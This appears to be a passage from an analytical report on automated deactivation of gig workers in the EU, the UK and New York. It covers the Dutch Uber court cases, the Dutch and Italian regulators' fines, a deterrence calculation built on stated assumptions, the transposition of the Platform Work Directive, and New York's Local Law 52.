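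Metikoš is not convinced by the narrow reading. The court admitted that the Dutch text of Article 15, read literally, could cover decisions that software only helps to make, but it relied on the English and French versions to exclude them. Those versions give a right to information "at least in those cases" that fall under Article 22, and Metikoš argues this phrase can just as well refer to automated decisions in general. The Austrian data protection authority took the broader view in 2020, when it granted a request about a decision that was not fully automated.

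If an employee really makes the final decision, the driver loses the right to learn how the software worked, even if a flag from the software was the main reason for the decision. The driver whom Uber had interviewed also lost a request for information for this reason. The Directive's broader right to an explanation should close much of this gap, except for business users.

Where the right did apply, the court was fairly generous to drivers. Uber had to disclose which factors its software had considered and, in general terms, how much weight they carried. The information had to be complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons for the decision. Uber objected that this would expose trade secrets and help fraudsters avoid detection. The court replied that refusing to disclose anything was disproportionate and unnecessary, since Uber could give part of the information and keep the rest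 confidential.

The same approach helped the drivers in the two data cases. According to Metikoš, the court granted most of their requests, which covered ride matching, fare calculation and Ola's score for how likely a driver was to be committing fraud. In 2021 the district court had dismissed the claim about ride matching.

Drivers had to go back to court to get the information. On 5 October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that Uber had failed to comply with the appeal judgment in the case of two drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal. Uber had sent them more details about the human review, which the appeal court had already found inadequate, but nothing about the automated flags that had started it. ADCU reports that Uber also tried to argue again that the decisions had not been automated. The judge suggested that Uber might be deliberately withholding information to protect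 its business model.

By then Uber owed €584,000 in penalties, or 146 days at the court's rate of €4,000 a day. Uber asked for a cap, and the judge refused because she thought a high, unlimited penalty could give the company enough reason to comply.

The same ruling let Uber keep some details of its software secret. A third driver, who was apparently also among the winners on appeal, asked for more detail about why the software had flagged him. Uber had told him that an automated rule used the number of cancelled rides that had earned him a cancellation fee, the number of rides he had completed, and the ratio between the two. He had collected a disproportionate number of fees in a short time. TechCrunch's *Uber still dragging its feet on algorithmic transparency, Dutch court finds* (2023) reports his objection that he still didn't know the threshold. The judge accepted Uber's answer that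 revealing the exact ratio would make it "childishly easy" to commit fraud just below it.

This is a sensible compromise for fraud detection, but an honest driver can check only whether Uber counted his cancellations correctly, not whether the threshold was reasonable.

In its statement on the ruling, Uber said that human teams had carried out the reviews and that this was standard practice. Uber did not address the appeal court's question, which was whether the employees' work affected the outcome. The court had not disputed that employees handled the files.

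### What the drivers got

| Case | Drivers | Time taken | What the court ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber deactivation | 4 | Filed October 2020; first ruling March 2021; appeal April 2023; penalty ruling October 2023 | Data for two drivers in 2021; an explanation for three after the appeal; €584,000 in penalties by October 2023 |
| Uber data access | 10 at first, 6 on appeal | Almost 25 months between the first ruling and the appeal | Most of the information requested on appeal |
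| Ola data access | 3 | Almost 25 months between the first ruling and the appeal | Data and an explanation in 2021; most of the information requested on appeal |
| Uber default judgment | 6 | Judgment in February 2021 | Reopened accounts and compensation, which Uber said it would contest |

The four cases began with 23 claimants, or fewer if anyone took part in two of them. The drivers in the deactivation case waited two and a half years for a court to agree that software had made the decisions about three of them. After three years, two still hadn't received the explanation the court ordered. Few drivers could wait that long for work, and the claimants would probably not have sued without support from a union and a campaign group.

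None of the four cases produced an order to reopen an account or replace lost earnings. WageIndicator and Metikoš both describe the appeals as requests for information, and the orders were about information too. The appeal court was not asked simply to decide whether the dismissals were fair. When the judge imposed the penalties in October 2023, no court in that case had yet assessed whether the drivers had committed fraud. The largest sum in any of the four cases was therefore a penalty for failing to explain a decision, and a driver whom Uber had wrongly accused could have won it without a court finding that he had not committed fraud.

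In terms of the three brakes, the cases achieved very little correction. They did give platforms a reason for redesign, since platforms now know that a Dutch court may ask what their reviewers did and whether anyone spoke to the driver. This makes it harder to rely on the "rubber stamp" that Narayanan and Kapoor expect from mandatory human approval. However, the Court of Appeal's reasoning does not bind courts in other member states, and none of the orders required Uber to interview drivers in future or to stop its software from flagging them.

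### Dutch cases since 2023

On 27 January 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal declined to treat all Uber drivers as employees, in a case between Uber and the Dutch trade union FNV (Eurofound, 2026). A lower court had ruled that they were employees. The appeal ruling was not about software, but it matters for deactivation because employee status would have given every driver the ordinary protection against unfair dismissal, whether or not an algorithm was involved.

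In September 2026, WIE International, a foundation linked to Worker Info Exchange, began a much larger case against Uber on behalf of drivers in the Netherlands, the UK and five other countries. The case involves about 241,000 drivers, according to the Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*. Uber categorically rejects the allegations, as MLex reports in *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers* (2026).

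This time the claimants are asking the court for remedies that the earlier cases did not deliver. They want it to stop the practices, make Uber destroy the personal data it used for its models, and award damages, according to WIE International's summary of the writ, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*. But the Article 22 claims cover only how Uber sets pay and allocates rides, not deactivation, for which the Dutch data protection authority had fined Uber €825 million the month before. Even a complete victory would therefore not require Uber to change how it closes accounts.

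## What have the fines punished, and did the practices stop?

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority (AP) fined Uber €824,990,000 for letting software block drivers' accounts without any human involvement. Uber says it ended one of the two practices in 2021 and the other in 2022, so the fine itself cannot be why it stopped. The Italian authority, the Garante, acted sooner against Foodinho, which runs the delivery app Glovo in Italy, but fined it far less. In 2024 the Garante found that Foodinho's riders still had no proper way to get a human to intervene.

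### What the Dutch authority found

The AP made its decision on 17 August and published it four days later. *When the Algorithm Fires You* (Paganini, 2026) quotes the authority's statement at length. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber used software to track drivers' behaviour and customer ratings. If the software flagged possible fraud, it blocked the account temporarily. It also temporarily blocked drivers whose ratings were too low, and made the block permanent if the ratings stayed low. Nobody assessed these cases before the drivers lost access.

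According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, the suspected frauds included taking unnecessary detours to inflate fares and accepting trips without intending to complete them. Software can easily measure a detour, but it's harder to tell whether the detour was necessary. If a driver went the long way because the police had closed a bridge, an employee could quickly find that out by asking.

In *Automated decisions* (2026), the French data protection authority (CNIL), which worked on the case with the AP, describes a "complete absence of human intervention". This goes further than the 2023 Amsterdam appeal ruling, in which Uber's staff in Kraków had at least handled the files. The AP found that no human was involved when the account was suspended. The two findings are compatible, because Uber's software could suspend a driver immediately for suspected fraud and leave the decision on permanent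 closure to the team in Kraków.

The decision also helps clarify whether a temporary block affects a driver significantly enough for Article 22 to apply, which the article's text leaves open. The two authorities think it can, because a driver who can't take rides earns nothing from the app. Uber says its fraud suspensions were usually brief. If the courts uphold the decision, a platform will find it harder to argue that a suspension is too minor to require human review.

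The AP found that Uber committed a second breach by not telling drivers enough about the automated decisions. *Uber fined €825m by Dutch privacy watchdog over driver deactivations* (Newman, 2026) explains that drivers could not properly understand or challenge a block without knowing the reasons for it. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (PPC Land, 2026) reports that the published summary does not divide the €825 million between the two breaches, so nobody outside the case can tell how much of the fine is for the lack of human involvement and how much is for the lack of information.

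Monique Verdier, the AP's deputy chair, said that a human should have looked at these decisions "first". She was therefore asking for humans to make the decisions, not just review them when drivers complain.

### How a French complaint led to three Dutch fines

The case began when Brahim Ben Ali, who leads a drivers' movement, and 170 other drivers in France complained, according to the press release *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority (AP)* (2026) from PersonalData.IO. This Swiss association, which helps people obtain the data that apps hold about them, had helped the drivers investigate how Uber blocked accounts. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, filed the complaint for them.

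PersonalData.IO dates the complaint to 2019. CNIL, the French authority, dates it to 2020 and says the organisation added to it in 2021. CNIL's date is probably better for measuring delay, because CNIL received the complaint.

Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, so the Dutch authority (AP) had to lead the investigation under the GDPR's "one-stop shop". The French authority forwarded the complaint, and the AP opened its inquiry in April 2021, according to Taylor Wessing's *Dutch DPA imposes record breaking fine of EUR 290 million*. The French authority helped carry out the checks, analyse the evidence and examine the draft decision. The one-stop shop spares a company a separate investigation in every country where it operates, but it also means that drivers in Paris depend on how quickly the Dutch authority works.

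The AP dealt with the complaint in three parts, and automated blocking came last:

- On 11 December 2023 it fined Uber €10 million. Uber had not fully disclosed how long it kept drivers' data or which countries outside Europe it shared the data with, and it had obstructed drivers who tried to use their privacy rights, according to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €10m over drivers rights* (2024).
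- On 22 July 2024 it fined Uber €290 million for sending drivers' data to the United States without adequate protection. Corder (2024), in *Uber slapped with $324 million fine for sharing drivers’ personal details*, reported that Uber planned to appeal.
- On 17 August 2026 it imposed the €825 million fine for automated decisions and for failing to explain them.

The AP had also fined Uber €600,000 in 2018, before any of these drivers complained. The four fines add up to about €1.13 billion, but only the last one concerns software that blocks people from working. The total is therefore about €300 million more than the fine for automated deactivation.

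### Uber's defence and its appeal

Uber disputes the AP's claim that software sometimes permanently deactivated drivers with persistently low ratings. It told Reuters that it had never automated such decisions. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, reports a weaker denial, that Uber "no longer" does this through automated systems alone. That wording implies that Uber once did, but it may just be a loose paraphrase, since Gore-Langton takes Uber's comments from Reuters.

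If Uber is right, its software only suspended people, and the AP was seriously mistaken about the harshest measure in the case. The finding on suspensions would still stand, and the suspensions would still breach Article 22 if they were significant. The appeal judges will presumably want to see what happened inside the company when a rating fell below the threshold.

Uber also considers the fine disproportionate, partly because the practices affected few drivers. It says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low customer ratings in 2021. If those were the only drivers in the case, the fine would be about €6.5 million per driver. If Uber had deactivated the same number every year from 2018 to 2022, the total would be 630 drivers, and the fine would be about €1.3 million per driver.

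But the figure of 126 leaves out drivers the software suspended on suspicion of fraud, who could be a much larger group. PPC Land notes that the AP has not published a total. Uber's figure suggests that permanent removal for low ratings was rare in Europe, whether a person or software made the decision. It is weak evidence of how often software stopped a driver from working for a few days.

The fine is large mainly because Uber is a large company. The AP set it at about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, which was about €44.5 billion. That is less than half the maximum the GDPR allows, which is 4% of turnover, or roughly €1.78 billion. For comparison, all the data protection authorities in the European Economic Area together imposed about €1.15 billion in GDPR fines in 2025.

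Reuters reported on 21 August that Uber would appeal, and *Dutch regulator fines Uber €824.99m over automated driver dismissals* (Vimal, 2026) reported three days later that it had. According to Newman, the company could take several years to exhaust its options. Uber is also still fighting the 2023 and 2024 fines.

Some of these fines may shrink. A May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land found that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far had been annulled in court or was still being contested. That share includes undecided cases, so it doesn't measure the chance of winning an appeal. Still, Uber could end up paying an amount quite different from the announced €825 million.

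None of the money goes to the drivers. PersonalData.IO's founder, Paul-Olivier Dehaye, told Reuters that the group is preparing a class action to seek compensation for them. A driver whom Uber wrongly suspended in 2019 could learn in 2026 that the suspension was illegal and still have to sue for the lost income.

### Did Uber stop because of the law?

The AP says that Uber has stopped the violations, so this doesn't depend only on the company's word. The more exact dates come from an Uber spokesperson, who said that temporary "fraud waitlisting", the company's name for its automatic suspensions, ended in 2021 and that deactivations based on ratings ended in 2022, according to Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026).

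The GDPR did not stop the practices at first. Its ban on solely automated decisions took effect in May 2018, but Uber kept making them for roughly three more years in fraud cases and about four in ratings cases. If Uber's lawyers warned it about Article 22 in 2018, the warning did not end these decisions.

The law may have had more effect later. The French complaint arrived in 2020, and the drivers with the Kraków case went to court in Amsterdam that October. The first rulings came in February and March 2021, and the Dutch investigation opened in April. Uber ended its automatic fraud suspensions that year. A company under investigation has an obvious reason to remove the step investigators are asking about, and the order of events fits that explanation.

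The timing also fits other explanations. Uber may have decided that it was losing too many good drivers to false alarms, or it may have replaced an old system for technical reasons. The spokesperson gave dates but no motive in the published comments. Without internal documents, or a comparison with countries that have no such rule, the timing is only moderate evidence that legal pressure caused the change.

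The same complaint also covered Uber's transfers of drivers' data to the United States. WIE International, which is suing Uber over this among other things, says the transfers lacked valid safeguards from 6 August 2021 to 27 November 2023. If those dates are right, the violation began four months after the Dutch inquiry opened and lasted more than two years, so being under investigation evidently didn't make Uber careful about everything. However, data transfers are a different matter from blocking accounts, and the rules on them were changing at the time.

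"Stopped" here means only that Uber no longer runs the particular automated practices that the AP examined. It doesn't mean that the AP has checked whether Uber's current reviewers are careful, how long they spend on a case, or whether they ever disagree with the software.

### Foodinho, fined twice

The Italian cases are smaller but better evidence of what happens after a fine, because the Garante investigated the same company again. Garante's *Abstract of Italian SA's order as issued against Foodinho S.r.l* summarises the first decision, of 10 June 2021. The Spanish authority could have claimed the case because Glovo is a Spanish company, but it agreed in November 2019 that Italy should handle it, since the riders involved worked only in Italy.

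Foodinho used two automated systems. The "excellence system" scored and ranked riders, and those with higher scores could book their working hours first. The other, Jarvis, allocated orders. Either system could leave a rider without work even if their account stayed open. For example, a rider with a poor score might try to book Friday evening, find that better-ranked riders had taken every slot, and earn nothing that night.

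The Garante accepted that these decisions were necessary for the contract with the riders, so the contract exception to Article 22 applied and Foodinho could legally leave them to software. But it found that the company had broken Article 22(3) by not giving riders the three safeguards that come with the exception, including a way to reach a human. The AP was stricter in the Uber case, where it found a breach of the ban itself.

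Foodinho's €2.6 million fine covered many breaches besides the missing human intervention. The company had not told riders that it was scoring them, had kept data on their routes for ten months, and had let too many of its staff see too much of their data. It had also failed to carry out a data-protection impact assessment. The part of the fine for the missing human intervention was therefore probably well under €2.6 million.

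The orders that came with the fine were more ambitious. Foodinho had to provide the three safeguards, check regularly that its algorithms' results were fair and accurate, and prevent customers' and retailers' feedback from leading to discrimination. It had to repeat the check on feedback whenever it changed how the algorithm used ratings. In terms of the three brakes, the orders aimed at redesign and correction, and the Garante did not tell Foodinho to switch either system off.

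The company gave an early sign that it would be slow to comply. By the time of the order, it had published a new privacy notice on its website, but the Garante found that the new notice had similar faults to the one inspectors had already criticised.

In October 2022 a rider in Florence died after a road accident during a Glovo delivery. The company then sent him a standard message saying it had deactivated his account because he had not complied with its terms and conditions. The message caused outrage in Italy, and the Garante opened a new inquiry. The message does not establish that the deactivation was automated, because somebody may have closed the account deliberately, for example so that nobody else could use it, and the system may then have sent its usual text. But clearly nobody had considered whether the message was appropriate for this rider before it went out.

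In November 2024 the Garante fined Foodinho €5 million for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 riders. It found that the company was still making automated decisions about them without the Article 22(3) safeguards that the regulator had ordered in 2021. It told Foodinho to introduce those safeguards and to rewrite the messages that riders get when it blocks or deactivates an account. It also banned the company from using facial recognition to check riders' identity.

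Foodinho had challenged the first fine in the meantime. A court in Milan ruled in its favour in 2022, but Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation, overturned that ruling in September 2023. The company therefore had a favourable judgment for over a year, which may explain part of the delay. It doesn't explain all of it, because giving riders a human contact would have been sensible and fairly cheap whatever happened to the fine.

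The Garante also fined Deliveroo's Italian company €2.5 million in July 2021. That case involved about 8,000 riders and similar faults, including a lack of transparency about the software that assigned orders and shifts. The authority had now penalised two competitors within two months, which may have mattered more than the size of the fines. A company is less likely to worry that a rival will gain an advantage by ignoring a rule if the rival has just been fined for ignoring it too.

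### How long it took

| Case | What set it off | Fine | Time from trigger to fine | Time since the conduct ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, automated blocks | French complaint, 2020; Dutch inquiry, April 2021 | August 2026 | About 6 years from the complaint; 5 years and 4 months from the inquiry | 4 to 5 years |
| Uber, data transfers | The same complaint and inquiry | July 2024 | 3 years and 3 months from the inquiry | 8 months |
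| Foodinho, first fine | Italy takes the case, November 2019 | June 2021 | Less than 19 months | Still going on |
| Foodinho, second fine | Rider's death, October 2022 | November 2024 | About 25 months | Still going on |
| Deliveroo Italy | Inspections in 2019 | July 2021 | About 2 years | Not clear |

The delay in the main Uber case was about eight years, measured from the first violations. The delay before Foodinho's first fine was at most three years, counting from the day the GDPR took effect. Its second fine came three years and five months after the first.

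The Garante was faster because it could inspect a company in its own country about workers there, and it didn't have to agree a draft with other authorities. The Uber case was also larger, and the AP had good reason to prepare thoroughly for one of the biggest GDPR fines ever. But the AP took two years longer over the automated blocks than over the data transfers, although both came from the same complaint.

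The delay matters more for deactivation than for most privacy violations, because a driver without an income can't wait six years to learn whether the company broke the law. It also weakens any claim that fines slow the adoption of automated decisions, because a company can install a system, run it for years and replace it with a newer one before being fined.

### Would an €825 million fine change the calculation?

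A simple calculation suggests that it should. All the figures except the fine are assumptions. Suppose a platform's software flags 100,000 drivers a year for possible fraud, and employees who cost €30 an hour spend 15 minutes reviewing each case before the platform blocks anyone. The reviews would take 25,000 hours and cost €750,000 a year, or €3.75 million over five years.

Suppose that the platform risks one fine of €825 million if it skips the reviews, and that reviewing every case removes this risk. Skipping the reviews saves €3.75 million, which equals the expected cost of the fine if its probability is 3.75 divided by 825, or about 0.45%. If the company thinks the chance of such a fine over those five years is higher than that, reviewing every case is cheaper.

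The sum leaves out some large costs, above all what fraudsters take while their cases wait for a reviewer. Suppose 20% of the flagged drivers are committing fraud and each costs the platform another €500 during the wait. That adds €10 million a year, far more than the reviewers' wages. The fine may also be reduced on appeal, and the company pays it years after making the savings, when the money is worth less to it. The table adds these factors one at a time, again with assumed figures.

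| Assumptions | Cost of reviewing for five years | Fine | Probability at which they are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' time only | €3.75 million | €825 million | 0.45% |
| Add fraud losses of €10 million a year | €53.75 million | €825 million | 6.5% |
| Courts also halve the fine | €53.75 million | €412.5 million | 13% |
| The fine also comes at the end of year eight, with future money discounted at 8% a year | €42.9 million | €223 million | 19% |

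Under the last set of assumptions, a company that cared only about money would need to expect a fine of this size about one time in five. The result depends heavily on the fraud losses. If the extra loss per fraudster is €50, the break-even probability in the second row falls from 6.5% to about 1%. Only the platforms know their own figures, so it is hard for outsiders to judge whether a platform that blocks workers before investigating is protecting itself from theft or just saving on staff.

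The sum omits some factors that count against its conclusion. Blocking honest drivers costs a platform money, since it loses their work and has to recruit others, so careful reviews could pay for part of themselves. The AP also used Uber's turnover in the year before the decision, so a growing company may face a bigger fine the longer the case takes, which offsets some of the discount for delay.

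It is also too optimistic to assume that reviewing removes the risk. After the Kraków ruling, a platform could pay for 100,000 quick reviews a year and still be in breach. A review that included a phone call to the driver might take 45 minutes instead of 15, which would triple the wage bill to €2.25 million a year. In the simplest version of the calculation, this would still be worth it at a probability of about 1.4%.

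The likelihood of a fine is uncertain. According to PPC Land, figures from the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, show that the Dutch authority imposed fines in 0.03% of its cases between 2018 and 2023. This is far below every threshold in the table, but the two can't be compared directly. The 0.03% is a share of all cases, most of them probably small, while the thresholds refer to the chance that one large platform will receive one large fine at some point. A company with tens of thousands of drivers gives many people a reason to complain, and in Uber's case a single complaint led to three fines.

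On the other hand, somebody has to complain. In a survey the AP published in April 2026, almost 40% of people in the Netherlands did not know they have a legal right to have a person step in when software makes a decision about them, according to PPC Land. The French drivers had support from a movement, a human rights organisation and an association of data specialists. Riders for a smaller app in a smaller city may have no such support.

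Smaller companies also receive smaller fines. Suppose a platform the size of Foodinho has 10,000 flags a year. Reviewing them would then cost €75,000 a year, or €375,000 over five years. Even the simplest version of the calculation gives a break-even probability of about 14% for the €2.6 million fine of 2021, and 7.5% for the €5 million fine of 2024. Foodinho's first fine was therefore a much weaker deterrent than Uber's, even allowing for the difference in company size, which is consistent with the Garante finding the same fault again three years later.

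Uber also couldn't have known the right number for this calculation in 2018, because no authority had yet imposed a large fine under Article 22. The Italian fines of 2021 would have suggested a risk of a few million euros. The €825 million fine can't have deterred anyone before August 2026. Platforms now deciding whether to let software block accounts can include it in their estimates, but they also know that Uber has appealed and that the final figure may be years away.

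## Are the newer rules in force?

The Directive's rules are not in force in most of the EU. When the deadline passed on 2 December 2026, at most three of the 27 member states had written them into national law, so most drivers and couriers still had only the GDPR to protect them from being blocked by software. New York City passed a different kind of rule for Uber and Lyft drivers, but a federal judge blocked it a week before it was due to start.

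### How many countries have a law?

The campaign group Human Rights Watch found that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had a law in late November. Eight other countries, including Germany, had not published a draft. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), who both work for Human Rights Watch, repeat this count in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* and add that about half of the remaining 24 countries were debating a bill.

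Two other counts from the same autumn found that no country had fully transposed the Directive. One is The Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026), a law-firm briefing dated 27 October. The other is Thoughts of European's *Zero for 27* (2026), a personal blog post that gives the position in late September.

Most of the difference comes from dates and definitions. Slovakia's parliament passed its law on 23 September, but the law applied only from the deadline, so a strict count in October would leave it out. Estonia's bill was still awaiting its first reading in mid-October, and parliament passed it within weeks.

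It is fairly certain that two of the three countries have implemented the whole Directive, and possible that Italy has. According to Thoughts of a European, Italy had presumed since May that delivery riders were employees, but the decree covering the rest of the Directive was still in committee in October. Either Italy adopted that decree within about six weeks, or the later count includes a partial law. For Italy and Slovakia, Simet and Bacciarelli link to a company's online tracker, which doesn't settle the question.

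Several other countries have older rules that overlap with part of the Directive, but these mostly concern employment status. Parekh and Bell note in *EU Platform Work Directive* that Spain introduced a presumption of employment in 2021 and Belgium in 2023, and that Spain's applies only to delivery work. Such a presumption can help a courier claim the minimum wage or protection against unfair dismissal, but it doesn't require anyone to review her case before the app locks her out.

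The late governments give different reasons. French law already presumed that registered platform workers were independent, so France has to undo its own law. Its labour minister said in September that parliament was unlikely to vote on a bill before its session ends in February 2027, ahead of the presidential election. Latvia's welfare ministry blamed objections from interested parties and the extra consultations they led to. It sent its bill to other ministries only on 14 October and gave no completion date, according to Jauns.lv's *Два года оказалось мало*. Poland published a draft in August but also missed the deadline, as Interia Wydarzenia's *Minął unijny termin. Polsce grożą dotkliwe kary* (2026) reported that day.

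Delays like these are common and don't show that governments object to requiring human decisions in particular. Member states missed about 29% of their deadlines for writing directives into national law between 2012 and 2023 (5,902 of 20,076), according to Thoughts of a European. Still, rules that take effect late in nearly every country are a weak check on high-stakes AI, whatever the reason for the delay.

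### What the national laws do with the human-decision rule

Estonia kept the full rule. ERR News' *Platform Work Act passes, boosting rights for Bolt, Wolt drivers and couriers* reports that a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. If software supported or triggered the restriction, the platform must explain it in writing. Workers can also ask for a human review, and the platform has 14 days to respond.

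This was the minimum the Directive allows, and Estonia chose it after lobbying by Bolt and Wolt, the ride-hailing and delivery companies that dominate the debate there. According to ERR News' *Wolt wants parts of new platform work legislation dropped*, Wolt had wanted less and asked the government to replace "continuous" human oversight of the software with oversight at regular intervals, because "continuous" seemed to require someone watching without a break. It also wanted an exemption from the duties on algorithmic management wherever they would expose trade secrets or undermine fraud prevention.

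The first request is reasonable, since nobody can watch every automated decision as it happens. The second could have left the law with little effect. Suspected fraud is one of the main reasons platforms give for blocking people instantly, so an exception for fraud prevention might have covered many of the cases where workers most need human review.

In ERR News' *How will the incoming platform work law affect workers' security?*, Estonian economy minister Erkki Keldo defended the rule by saying that an algorithm must not be able to take away somebody's livelihood inside a "black box". Kaire Holts, who researches platform work at Tallinn University of Technology, said in the same report that the platforms had lobbied hard while workers' representatives seemed to be absent from the discussions.

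When Bolt said that the draft would not fundamentally change anything for it, the company was talking about whether its drivers would count as employees, according to ERR News' *Bolt*. Asked about automated decisions, its policy manager said it was too early to judge, so the earlier remark is not evidence that the human-decision rule is harmless or ineffective.

Poland's draft is close to the Directive but has a gap. According to The Legal 500's briefing, the draft requires human involvement in decisions to end a worker's contract or to restrict, suspend or delete an account. It leaves out decisions to restrict or suspend the contract, but a court could probably close that gap because the draft also covers any decision that causes equivalent harm. The briefing and press reports on the Estonian act both use "human review" and "human decision" for the same requirement. If the final Polish text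 also failed to distinguish the two, a platform could argue that it may block an account first and have a human review the decision later.

Witzak (2026), in *A window of opportunity at risk*, complains that the German debate has narrowed to employment status and the exact definition of control, and wants the law to include human review and safeguards against unexplained deactivation. In January 2026 Germany's Federal Labour Court held that a delivery area run purely through an app is not an "establishment" that can have its own works council, the elected body that normally represents employees in consultations about software. The new law will have to give that role to someone else.

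The uneven timetable may at least produce some evidence, because it allows a kind of comparison that Uber's abandoned practices didn't. Bolt and Wolt both operate in Estonia, which has passed the rule, and in Latvia, which hasn't. If the companies begin to block fewer people, or block them more slowly, in Estonia but not in Latvia, the law would be a likely explanation.

### What a missed deadline means for a courier

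Suppose the courier whose phone lost its signal inside apartment blocks works in Warsaw. Software locks her account on Monday morning, and nobody looks at the case until Tuesday. The lock would be unlawful in a country that had written the Directive into national law. Poland has not yet done so, and she can't use Article 10(5) against the platform, because until then the Directive binds the state but not a private company. The EU's Court of Justice settled this point in *Marshall* (1986) and *Faccini Dori* (1994).

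Polish courts must still interpret existing law in line with the Directive where possible, but they can't impose a duty that no reading of that law supports. The data protection authority can't fine the platform for breaking Article 10(5).

She could in theory sue the Polish state. Since *Francovich* (1991), people have been able to claim damages from a government for losses caused by its failure to transpose a directive. According to Thoughts of a European, such a case would probably take years. It would also be hard for her to win, because she would have to show that the missing law caused her loss. The state could argue that an employee looking at the same location data on Monday would have locked the account anyway.

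In the meantime, the GDPR applies in full, because it is a regulation and binds companies without any national law. The platform still needs an exception under Article 22 for Monday's lock, and the courier can ask for her data, complain to the authority, claim compensation and usually get a human review. She does not yet have the Directive's ban without exceptions or its shorter deadlines.

The EU can fine the late governments. The European Commission first sends a formal warning letter. If the government still doesn't act, the Commission can take it to the Court of Justice, which can impose a lump sum and daily penalties. Human Rights Watch lists examples from 2025. The court fined Germany €34 million for being late with a directive protecting whistle-blowers. For being late with a directive on work-life balance, it fined Belgium €2.4 million, Ireland €1.5 million, and Spain €6.8 million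 plus €19,700 a day.

These sums are small for a state. Germany's fine was about 4% of the one the Dutch authority imposed on Uber, and Spain's daily penalty adds up to about €7 million a year. The court also fined Germany more than three years after the whistle-blower deadline, and on that timetable a fine over platform work would come in 2030. None of the money would go to couriers. The threat of a fine may still get some governments to act sooner, before any judgment, and that is probably its main use.

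On deadline day, the Commission had not yet penalised any member state. Roxana Mînzatu, the vice-president responsible, asked member states to write the Directive into law "swiftly, fully and effectively", The Brussels Times reported.

### The pressure to loosen the rules

Some governments may be waiting because they hope the Directive will change. Employers' groups have asked the Commission to rewrite parts of it, and Human Rights Watch points out that the EU weakened its corporate sustainability rules earlier in 2026. This is plausible but hard to prove, since outsiders can't tell whether a government is stalling or just slow.

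The other target is Article 22 of the GDPR, which matters more while the Directive is not in effect. The article currently bans solely automated decisions, with three exceptions. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would rewrite it as permission for companies to make such decisions in those three situations. The proposal would also specify that a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it.

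That addition would weaken the Warsaw courier's argument that Monday's lock was not an emergency, because the platform could reply that it doesn't matter whether an employee could have checked first. She would still have the right to a review afterwards.

The Commission says this clarifies the law and gives companies legal certainty. The different findings on Foodinho and Uber suggest that the current article does leave room for doubt. AK Europa objects to losing the general ban.

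The member states' draft compromise left this change out. The ban stays as it is unless the member states and the European Parliament agree to restore the change in their negotiations.

Britain, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, has already gone further. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with a set of new articles. A company can now let software make significant decisions about people on almost any of the legal grounds for using personal data, rather than only the three allowed before. In return, it must tell the person about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. Stricter limits still apply to sensitive data, and these could help a driver locked out by face-matching software.

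A driver in Birmingham therefore still has a right to human review, but has lost most of the grounds for arguing that a machine should not have made the decision at all. Of the three brakes, Britain has kept correction but given up most of prevention.

Supporters of the British change argued that the old article was confusing and discouraged useful automation, and that the safeguards protect people well enough. Narayanan and Kapoor might partly agree, since they dislike laws that depend only on whether a decision is fully automated. The argument against the change is that safeguards people have to request protect only those who know they can request them, and many people in the Dutch survey didn't know this.

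### New York's Local Law 52

New York City tried to restrict the reasons for deactivating drivers instead of specifying who must decide. Under the bill, according to intro.nyc's bill-tracking page, *NYC Council Introduction 276* (2024), Uber and Lyft could deactivate a driver only for just cause, for a genuine economic reason or because another law required it, and would usually have to warn the driver first. A driver could challenge the decision with the company or ask a city department to investigate. If the deactivation was found to be wrongful, the driver could get their account and lost pay back.

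Just-cause rules and human-review rules protect workers in different ways. An employee might read a driver's file carefully and then remove him because of one bad rating, which could satisfy a human-review rule but probably not a just-cause rule. Software might also correctly identify a driver who had been sharing his account, so a removal without human review could still have just cause. A just-cause rule could still make companies use more people, because somebody has to be able to defend the decision later.

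The city council passed the bill on 18 December 2025. Mayor Eric Adams, who called it an "expensive new government program", vetoed it on his last day in office, amNewYork reported, and the council overrode him in January. According to Legal Newsline's *Will NYC get to veto Uber, Lyft decisions on drivers?*, the city's budget office expected about 2,000 claims a year and a need for 170 staff, including 105 lawyers, at $23 million a year. That is $11,500 per claim, far more than the few euros that a quick check before a worker is blocked might cost. However, the city would be settling disputes, not just looking at flags.

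The law required 14 days' notice, with broad exceptions. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2026) explains how the department meant to apply them. A company could remove a driver immediately for egregious misconduct, account sharing or a pattern of repeated fraud, or if it reasonably decided the driver posed an unreasonable risk to the public. It could also lock a driver out while it investigated, because a restriction would count as a deactivation only after 72 hours in a row or 168 hours in total within a year.

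Under the law, a driver could therefore lose almost three days' income without notice. The Directive is stricter here because it requires a human decision from the start. New York would have been stricter later, when the company had to justify removing a driver permanently.

The department's proposed remedies were also limited. If a company had a good reason for deactivating a driver but sent a faulty notice, she could get $500 but would not get her account back. The law left existing arbitration agreements in place, and the department understood that both Uber and Lyft have them, so nearly all private claims would go to arbitrators chosen under the companies' contracts. Drivers could still complain to the department, which could take a case to the city's administrative tribunal.

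Uber and Lyft sued in June, arguing that the law violated their rights to free speech and due process and would keep dangerous drivers on the road. Uber's strongest practical point is that it can't prove some accusations. If a passenger reports an assault and the driver denies it, the company may have to decide on poor information, and it would rather remove an innocent driver than keep a guilty one. It also has a financial reason for this preference, since it faces nearly 4,000 sexual assault cases in a single federal proceeding.

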